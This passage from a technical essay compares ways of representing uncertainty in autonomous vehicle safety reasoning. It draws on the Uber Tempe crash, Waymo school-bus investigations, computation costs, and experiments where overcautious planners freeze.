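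Uber's system already had a class for objects it didn't recognize, but by default it predicted that these objects would not move, which made the situation worse.

The system detected the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. The system was also designed not to brake at full force if braking could only soften a collision. It relied on the human operator to intervene, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about one second before the crash. The SUV hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h). The NTSB also criticized Uber's safety culture and its poor supervision of operators, so the software's predictions were only part of the cause.

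### Which representation would have helped?

Nobody can rerun the crash, so the answer has to be reconstructed, starting with how late the SUV could have braked and still stopped in time. Uber's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by at most 5 m/s² each second. From 20 m/s (45 mph), the SUV would have covered about 26 m while the braking built up and 16 m afterwards, or 42 m in total. According to the NTSB, the SUV was 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. It could therefore have stopped in time if braking had begun at least 2.3 seconds before impact, ignoring any delay in the brakes.

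Assigning probabilities to the classes would not have been enough. Suppose the system had given her a 50% chance of being a vehicle, 30% of being a bicycle and 20% of being something else. Until 2.3 seconds before impact, all the paths it predicted for those classes missed the SUV, so any weighted average would have put the chance of a collision at zero. Adding a crossing to the possible paths would have changed that. If the system had allowed a 10% chance that she was a pedestrian and a 50% chance that a pedestrian there would cross, the estimated chance of a collision would have been 5%, ten times the shuttle's threshold for stopping.

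A set would have helped if its bound had applied to objects of every class. When the lidar first detected her, 5.2 seconds before impact, she was about 6.5 m from the SUV's lane. (This estimate uses the road's dimensions in the NTSB report and assumes a steady walking speed.) An object moving at 2 m/s could cover that distance in 3.3 seconds, so a set that allowed that speed in any direction would have included a person in front of the SUV. But stopping takes about 3.6 seconds, so the same rule would make the SUV slow down for every unidentified object within 7 m of its lane, an area that includes much of the pavement on an ordinary city street. A set that assumed vehicles keep to their lanes would have failed just as Uber's predictions did.

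The changing labels could have produced a conflict between masses. If each label had a mass of 0.8, the change from "vehicle" to "bicycle" would have put 0.64 on the empty set 2.6 seconds before impact, 0.3 seconds before the last chance to stop. The earlier changes between "vehicle" and "other" would have counted as conflict only if "other" meant "not a vehicle" rather than "could be anything". The system would also have needed a rule to slow down when its labels conflicted.

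An open-world reasoner would not have concluded that she would stay out of the lane. But it would have made the SUV brake only if it had a rule requiring proof of a clear path, and that rule would make the SUV brake almost everywhere.

A shared record could have helped before the trip began. Uber's operators were trained for people crossing outside crosswalks, and they told investigators after the crash that they occasionally encountered them. Recording that the software couldn't reliably predict these crossings would have given the company a reason to lower the speed on that road or improve the software first.

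The closest thing to a test is Uber's own simulation, described in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes. It then ran a later version on the sensor data from the crash. According to Uber, this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This version included other improvements, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the past positions. But it does suggest that a better prediction could have prevented the crash without a new theory of uncertainty.

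### Investigations in 2025 and 2026

More recent investigations show that driving systems still act on wrong assumptions, though not always of the same kind. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating driverless Waymo taxis that had passed stopped school buses. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some vehicles stopped for a bus, then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

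*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that it had designed its vehicles to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A taxi waiting behind or beside a bus could therefore judge that it was blocking the bus. The design covered school buses but applied the wrong expectation to one that was letting children off. Uber's software made a similar mistake when it assumed that a "vehicle" in a lane would drive along it.

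Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency as saying "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after the update. The count isn't adjusted for how many buses the taxis met before and after the update, so it doesn't show that the fix made no difference. The inquiry is not a finding of fault, and Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

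Asking for help also has limits, because a vehicle can flag its uncertainty and still get a wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports, from the NTSB's preliminary findings, that the worker wrongly answered no and the taxi drove past the bus.

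Less than two weeks later, a Waymo taxi in Santa Monica hit a child who ran into the road from between stopped vehicles. According to Waymo, as quoted in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the taxi detected her as soon as she emerged and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. She had minor injuries. If that account is right, Waymo's system, unlike Uber's, responded promptly to a person crossing where drivers don't expect one. NHTSA is investigating whether the taxi should have been driving more slowly near a school.

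NHTSA is also examining crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software failed to alert drivers in fog and other poor visibility, according to AP's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026). Engineers expect fog, so the question in these cases is whether the software detects that it has left the conditions in which it works.

### Is ontological uncertainty a separate kind?

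Gansch and Adee argue that ontological uncertainty, which arises when something in the environment is missing from the model, is distinct from epistemic uncertainty because it needs different remedies. More observations reduce epistemic uncertainty by making the estimated error rates of an existing model more accurate. If the model lacks a kind of object, developers have to study the environment again and extend the model. Gansch and Adee also doubt that a vehicle can be built to tolerate such gaps while it drives, since its developers can include only what they already know. They put more trust in monitoring vehicles in use and updating them. They say that ontological uncertainty never disappears in an open environment, so developers should address it explicitly in the safety argument.

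Gansch and Adee acknowledge that earlier work used only two kinds of uncertainty, aleatory and epistemic. There is a strong case for keeping just those two. A class of objects missing from the model is a gap in knowledge, which is what epistemic uncertainty means. Observation can reveal the gap, as the third planet in their example shows. Their network also treats the unknown object as an ordinary state with a probability of 0.1. If engineers can assign that probability, they already know that something may be missing, so the uncertainty is epistemic. Any uncertainty they can't assign a probability to plays no part in the calculation.

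The best reply to this argument comes from Bayes' rule. An outcome with a prior of zero stays at zero however much data the same model receives. Someone has to change the model, and a separate name is a reminder to budget for that work. The third kind is therefore useful for choosing remedies, but much less convincing as a third quantity for a safety reasoner to compute with.

The Tempe crash does not fully support either side. The software's list of possible pedestrian goals did not include crossing away from a crosswalk, and more driving with the same software would not have added it. Uber's vehicles had already travelled the route about 50,000 times. But the company trained its operators to expect such crossings, so calling this one an "unknown unknown" would excuse a gap that its engineers could have closed. The school-bus recall also raises doubts about Gansch and Adee's preferred remedy,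 because Waymo monitored and updated its vehicles and still had further incidents.

Supporters of two kinds can also point out that statisticians can estimate how much is missing. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If the shuttle's logs contain 10,000 encounters, and 12 kinds of object appear only once, the chance that the next encounter involves a new kind is about 12 / 10,000, or 0.12%. The estimate assumes that the next encounter comes from the same conditions as the logged ones, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new kind would be. It also requires someone to identify the unusual objects in the logs, because software that labels them all "other" would count them as a single kind.

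## What can a safety reasoner use in time?

Engineers can take weeks to count the unfamiliar objects in the shuttle's logs, but the shuttle has a fraction of a second to decide how to respond to someone in its path. At 5 m/s, every 0.1 seconds of calculation adds half a metre to the 6.7 m it needs to stop. Other decisions are less urgent, so the best representation depends partly on which part of the system uses it.

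### Four users of the same uncertainty

| User | What it decides | Time the shuttle can allow | Form that suits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Which path has an acceptable risk of collision | About 0.1 s | Probability |
| Safety filter | Whether to override the planner's next command | Well under 0.1 s | Set |
| ODD monitor | Whether the shuttle may operate in these conditions | Seconds to minutes | Ontology, or a look-up table made from one |
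| Safety argument | Whether the evidence still supports the safety claim | Hours to days | Opinions, kept in a shared record |

A planner compares many paths, so it needs to know how risky each one is, not just whether a collision is conceivable. In their review of contingency planning, Zheng and colleagues describe its task as finding the best way to drive for which

P(the vehicle stays safe) ≥ 1 − ε

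where ε is the risk the operator tolerates. They consider the exact problem intractable, partly because the possible futures multiply. If a nearby driver can yield, turn or go straight on at each of ten steps, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences. Planners therefore follow only a few branches, and choose a first stretch of path from which the vehicle can still respond to each of them.

A safety filter has a simpler job. It overrides the planner's command only if the command would take the vehicle out of a set S of safe states. For every state x in S, there must be a command u that keeps the next state, f(x, u), in S. For the shuttle and a person standing still, S contains the states in which the person's nearest possible position is at least 0.5v + v²/6 metres away, where v is the speed in metres per second. Checking this takes a few multiplications. Suppose that position is 7 m away and the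 planner wants to continue at 5 m/s. In 0.1 seconds the distance would be 6.5 m, which is too short to stop in, so the filter brakes now.

The filter needs information about what kind of situation it is in. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a vehicle could treat another driver's cut-in as certain once its estimated probability passes a threshold such as 95%. The filter's guarantee then depends on whether that estimate is reliable.

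The ODD monitor and the safety argument have more time, because weather and evidence change slowly. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats keeping a safety claim valid as a continuing task, because changes in hardware, calibration or human behaviour can undermine it. Opinions suit this task because their uncertainty shows which claims need more tests. The expiry dates in a shared record show which claims have lapsed.

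### What makes each calculation slow

A Bayesian network with 30 two-valued variables has 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of values. An exact algorithm avoids listing them all by summing out one variable at a time, and how much computation it needs depends on the largest group of variables it has to handle together. About 30 tables with eight entries each are enough if no group has more than three variables, but if the variables influence one another so heavily that one group contains all 30, the algorithm has to handle about a billion combinations.

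Engineers can keep the groups small by giving each node few parents and avoiding loops. They can also compute the answers in advance or estimate them from random samples, but sampling works poorly for rare events. If the chance of a pedestrian is near the shuttle's 0.5% threshold, only about five of 1,000 samples will contain a pedestrian, which is too few to tell whether the chance is above or below the threshold.

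With belief functions, the number of sets that can receive mass roughly doubles with each added class. Three classes form seven non-empty sets, and 20 classes form about a million. Combining two sensors' outputs by multiplying every pair of masses could take about a trillion multiplications. Faster algorithms need tens of millions of steps, which is still a lot to repeat ten times a second for every object.

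Engineers usually allow mass only on single classes and on "not known". With 20 classes, that leaves 21 masses per sensor and 441 products. They can add a few useful sets, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", with little extra computation. Dempster's rule produces no new sets from this list, but Dubois and Prade's rule, which dealt better with the contradictory camera and lidar, creates a new set whenever two classes conflict. An opinion on a yes-or-no statement has only three masses, so updating it takes almost no computation.

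Reasoning with the full OWL language can take time that grows faster than exponentially with the size of the ontology. One cause is "or", because the reasoner may have to try each alternative. Thirty two-way choices make about a billion combinations. OWL 2 EL, a restricted version, leaves out "or" and ∀, and its worst-case times grow much more slowly. To use it, engineers would have to rephrase the shuttle's third axiom, which uses ∀, as something like "a claim that applies in severe fog is unsupported", and have another program compare the visibility with 244 m. Zaki measured times of 2 to 30 seconds, so the reasoner still has to run in the background.

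Computing with sets can be very fast. A box needs two numbers per quantity, and moving it forward one step takes a handful of operations. The amount of computation grows when road users have choices. If each of five drivers may turn left, turn right or go straight on, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations to follow. A program can merge them into one large box, which is fast but includes positions nobody could reach. Following a neural network exactly is also slow, because many of its units behave differently above and below zero and the program may have to examine both cases for each. Engineers do such calculations before the drive, when they can run for days.

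### Measured run times

Published computation times suggest that a vehicle can use uncertainty within its planning cycle if engineers prepare the problem well. In *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, Xu, Park and colleagues (2026) simulated a vehicle crossing an intersection while another vehicle goes straight or turns. Their system estimates the other driver's intention and future path, then calculates the probability of a collision for each intention. If the probability for the most likely intention exceeds 1%, the system marks off a rectangle of lane that the other vehicle's predicted path doesn't touch, and the planner must keep its own vehicle inside that rectangle.

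This method uses probabilities to build a rectangular set, and planning inside it is an easy optimization problem. The full cycle took 12.7 ms on average, in which the shuttle would cover 6 cm. Another planner with the same predictions, but with the risk limit inside the optimization, took 22.6 ms, or 11 cm of travel. The paper doesn't name the processor. Chen and colleagues ran their simulated car's planner on a workstation with two Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards, where it issued 20 commands a second.

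Special hardware can be much faster. *Hardware implementation of timely reliable Bayesian decision-making using memristors* (2024) describes a circuit that applies Bayes' rule in under 0.4 ms. (A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it.) That is the time for one inference, not for a whole network. The circuit represents each probability as the share of ones in 100 random bits. This is precise enough for the paper's lane-change example, which starts from probabilities of 57% and 72%. But a 1.2% chance of a pedestrian, which should make the shuttle stop, would come out as zero about 30% of the time.

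### When every step assumes the worst

A fast calculation can still be too cautious to be useful. Suppose someone is standing 30 m ahead of the shuttle and 10 m to the side of its path. The shuttle would draw level with them in 6 seconds. With a position error of 1.2 m and a walking speed of up to 1.5 m/s, the person could by then be anywhere within 1.2 + 6 × 1.5 = 10.2 m of the reported position, including on the shuttle's path. A planner that must avoid all of these possible positions would find no way past, even though the person is standing still.

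Approximation can enlarge the set further. Suppose the set starts as an upright square, the motion turns it by 45° at each step, and the program encloses each result in a new upright square. Each new square has sides √2 times as long as the last, so after ten steps the program's square has sides 32 times as long as those of the true set. Shapes that can turn with the set, such as ellipsoids, avoid this problem.

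Looking less far ahead also helps. The shuttle only has to be able to stop safely at every moment, so it can look just 2.2 seconds ahead, the time it takes to stop, and update the set with each new reading. If it is 2 m wide, only people within 1 + 1.2 + 3.25 ≈ 5.5 m of the centre of its path matter. At 1 m/s, it stops sooner, and the distance falls to about 3.5 m. In a crowded car park, though, someone will nearly always be that close, so the shuttle will hardly move.

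According to Xu and colleagues, planners based on reachable sets can also freeze because they merge all possible manoeuvres into one region, regardless of how likely each is. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping immediately can itself be dangerous for a robot that is balancing or carrying a load.

A risk limit lets the shuttle ignore unlikely movements. Suppose one bystander in 1,000 steps into its path too late for it to stop. This 0.1% risk is below the 0.5% limit, so the shuttle drives on, and in 100,000 such encounters it hits about 100 people. Most operators would not accept that, so they would have to lower the limit, and the shuttle would then stop more often.

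### Caution and collisions in the same tests

Too much caution can be as unhelpful as too little. *PA-SaR* (2026) compares three controllers for search-and-rescue robots in 500 matched runs. The controller without a safety margin finished 97.2% of runs, but only 50.2% without a collision. The controller with a fixed margin around the planned path finished 34.4% of runs without a collision, and the one that adapted its margin to the situation finished 81.2%.

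Neither controller with a margin let a robot hit terrain or a victim, but fire remained a problem. The paper suggests, but hasn't verified, that if the spot where a robot stands catches fire, the controller may reject an escape because something could push the robot back into the flames.

*StochSIPP* (2026) describes a warehouse test in which every route passed through a gate whose state remained ambiguous. Planners that required certainty found no path. Permissive planners drove through the gate and collided in about half of 1,000 trials. A method called CAO* reached the goal every time without a collision, after 0.09 seconds of computing. The test shows the problem clearly, but its design ensured that both simple strategies would fail.

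*Robust Planning for Autonomous Driving via Mixed Adversarial Diffusion Predictions* (Zhao and Soatto, 2025) compares worst-case planning with risk limits when a pedestrian crosses illegally. Most of the planners sample several predictions of the pedestrian's movement from a learned model. The worst-case planner judges each path by its most harmful prediction, while the risk-limited ones restrict the share of predictions that end in a collision. The paper's own method judges each path by the average over a mixture of ordinary and deliberately dangerous predictions.

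| Planner | Score, pedestrian runs | Score, pedestrian walks slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 91.9 | 49.0 |
| No predicted collisions allowed | 74.4 | 92.8 |
| Up to 10% predicted collisions allowed | 71.3 | 100 |
| Mixture | 74.2 | 100 |

The worst-case planner did best with the runner and worst with the walker. A car that keeps its speed passes before the slow walker reaches its lane, but if it brakes, the walker enters the lane when the car has little room left to stop. Excessive caution probably causes collisions here, but the scores are not collision rates, because a car also scores zero for making too little progress. With other traffic added, the worst-case planner and the 10% limit scored almost the same, 81.3 and 80.7. When another vehicle ran a red light, the worst-case planner scored higher, 86.5 to 79.2.

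A risk limit doesn't always prevent freezing, as Xu and colleagues' 100 simulated crossings show.

| Planner | Collisions | Successful crossings | Planning cycles without a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the other driver's intention | 36% | 64% | 0% |
| Risk limit inside the optimization | 10% | 58% | 14.2% |
| Safe rectangle | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The second planner must keep an extra clearance of 2.33 standard deviations to limit the risk at each moment to 1%. This clearance is 1.4 m if the standard deviation is 0.6 m, but 4.7 m, wider than many lanes, if it is 2 m. When the planner found no solution, it repeated its last workable command, which sometimes led to a collision. In another 32% of trials, it neither collided nor reached the exit.

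With the rectangle, the planner had no collisions in 100 trials, but the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%. Crossings also took 1.9 times as long as on an empty road, compared with 1.2 times for successful crossings by the planner that ignored intentions. The other vehicle's position had simple random noise instead of a learned detector's errors. In tests with small robots, a motion-capture system supplied the positions, and the planner ran only twice a second. At that rate, the shuttle would travel 2.5 m between plans.

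*Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that two planners can behave very differently under the same safety limit. Both had to keep collisions below 5% when three vehicles met at an intersection. One waited for the other vehicles and had no collisions in 100 trials. The other accounted for how the vehicles would respond to one another, crossed first, and also stayed below 5%. Its calculation took longer but ran before the drive.

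A stated limit may also differ from the real risk. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) cites several studies in which collisions were much rarer than the limit allowed. This can happen when a planner divides the limit among the steps of a path. A 1% limit over 50 steps leaves 0.02% for each, which raises the required clearance from 2.33 to 3.54 standard deviations. If one constant error affects all 50 steps, the real risk is only 0.02%. The vehicle then keeps about 50% more clearance than the 1% limit requires and may freeze unnecessarily.

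None of these experiments compares a planner that stays out of full reachable sets with a risk-limited one. But they suggest that adapting the margin or risk estimate to the situation matters more than whether the final check uses a set or a probability.

### Passing on only the uncertainty that matters

Another way to save time is to leave out uncertainty that can't affect the decision. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, formally defines a combination of observations, knowledge and possible beliefs as relevant if removing any part of it would make the system do worse. A car approaching a crossing must slow down if people want to cross, so it doesn't need to know how many there are or what colour their shirts are. The number of people does matter if the car is also meant to save time and could take a detour.

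The method represents what the system believes separately from what is true, because the system can act only on its beliefs. An algorithm then searches for strategies that achieve the system's goals and identifies the information those strategies need. This also shows where knowledge could replace a sensor. If the shuttle's operator knew that fog never forms after ten in the morning, an afternoon service might not need a fog reading.

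Rakow intends the method for early design, with simple models. The method starts from a given model of the world and a given list of things the system can have beliefs about, so it can't identify a relevant object that is missing from both. Rakow leaves robustness to such gaps for future work.

Engineers can also test how much a working system depends on a piece of information by removing or degrading it. When Xu and colleagues replaced the estimated intention with a random one, collisions rose from 0% to 29%. A cruder forecast of the other vehicle's path raised them to 9%, and underestimating the uncertainty about the vehicles' positions raised them to 5%. The first result somewhat overstates how much the system depends on the intention estimate, because a random intention is wrong two times in three and so is worse than no information.

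SIGMA, Chen and colleagues' system for deciding when to query a model in the cloud, makes the choice during the drive. Its planner first finds a path that treats uncertain objects cautiously, with a cost J for delay, detours and harsh steering. SIGMA then compares this cost with the cost for each sampled version of the scene:

gain = average of (J for the cautious scene − J for the sampled scene) / J for the cautious scene

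If the cautious path costs 10, and half the samples allow a path that costs 6 while the rest still cost 10, the average cost is 8, a gain of 20%. SIGMA sends a query if the gain outweighs the query's cost and delay and it expects an answer before the car reaches the obstacle. If the answer arrives late or gives an unworkable path, the car follows its own plan.

The halved number of queries came from one test with four unfamiliar objects, where SIGMA made two queries and a system on a fixed schedule of one every 5 seconds made four. Average finish times were 22.4 seconds for SIGMA, 24.1 for the fixed schedule and 25.9 without cloud help. But the fixed schedule was slightly faster in another test with one unfamiliar object. In a test at a crossroads, the car without cloud help failed every time, because it treated a doghouse and an unfamiliar truck so cautiously that it had no workable path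 left.

The formula is better at finding unnecessary caution than hidden danger. The samples only move objects the detector has found, so a missed pedestrian contributes nothing to the gain. A sampled scene that is worse than the cautious one counts as a negative gain, even though finding out about it could prevent a crash. The detector also flagged only 61% of the unfamiliar objects in its test set as uncertain. A safety reasoner would need a separate check for dangers missing from the planner's information.

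### When there is no list of objects

All these methods need something to attach uncertainty to, such as an object's class or position. An end-to-end driving model, which turns camera images directly into a path or steering command, may provide neither. Xu and colleagues object that such a model absorbs uncertainty into its parameters, where nobody can inspect the safety margins. With such a model, the shuttle's reasoner would have no reported distance of 10 m to bound and no "path clear" report to combine with a miss rate.

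Supporters of end-to-end models can reply that object lists cause errors too, as the changing labels in Uber's software did in Tempe.

Engineers can also attach uncertainty to the model's output. They could train ten end-to-end models and compare the paths they propose, or use past errors to put a conformal bound around each path. If nine models propose driving on and one proposes stopping, the disagreement is a reason to slow the shuttle down. But the reasoner can't determine whether the problem lies in the scene or in the model, because the tenth model may have detected a person or misclassified a shadow. All ten models may also fail in the same situations.

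Some end-to-end models do produce lists of objects and predicted movements before they produce a plan. In *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) call for structured interfaces of this kind between perception, planning and control that also convey uncertainty. They consider verifying a whole system end to end computationally intractable, so they propose that engineers check each module under stated assumptions about the others. Their article is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

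An interface helps only if the model uses it. A network could output a correct list of objects but calculate its path from other internal signals, and then engineers would learn little about how the vehicle will drive by checking the list. They could test for this by deleting a pedestrian from the list and seeing whether the path changes.

For a vehicle in service, the most practical option may be to put a safety filter with its own sensors around the model. The filter needs the proposed command, the speed and a bound on the free space ahead, but no access to the network. A shared cause can still affect both, since fog can impair the filter's sensors and the driving model together. The ODD monitor and the safety argument are easier to keep, since they can work with weather readings, test results and incident counts.

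### The five views compared

| View | Question answered | Assumption needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is harm? | Realistic conditional probabilities, including how errors are related | Low for sparse graphs, exponential in the largest group of linked variables | Guessed inputs give a precise but wrong risk |
| Sets | Can harm happen within the bounds? | Valid bounds on errors and movements | Low for boxes, exponential if every choice gets its own set | The vehicle freezes, or the truth lies outside the set |
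| Belief functions | How much support comes from evidence, and how much is uncommitted? | Meaningful masses and a suitable rule for combining them | Low for opinions, but the number of possible sets doubles with each class | The combination rule gives a misleading answer when sources conflict |
| Ontology | Does this claim or number apply here? | Correct axioms and a correct description of the scene | Often seconds or more, low for a look-up table | A missing axiom or an arbitrary boundary gives no answer or the wrong one |
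| Shared record | Which uncertainties are known, and which entries are still valid? | Complete entries that someone keeps up to date | Low for reading, with the cost of combining entries left to another method | No rule exists for combining the entries, or an important one is missing |
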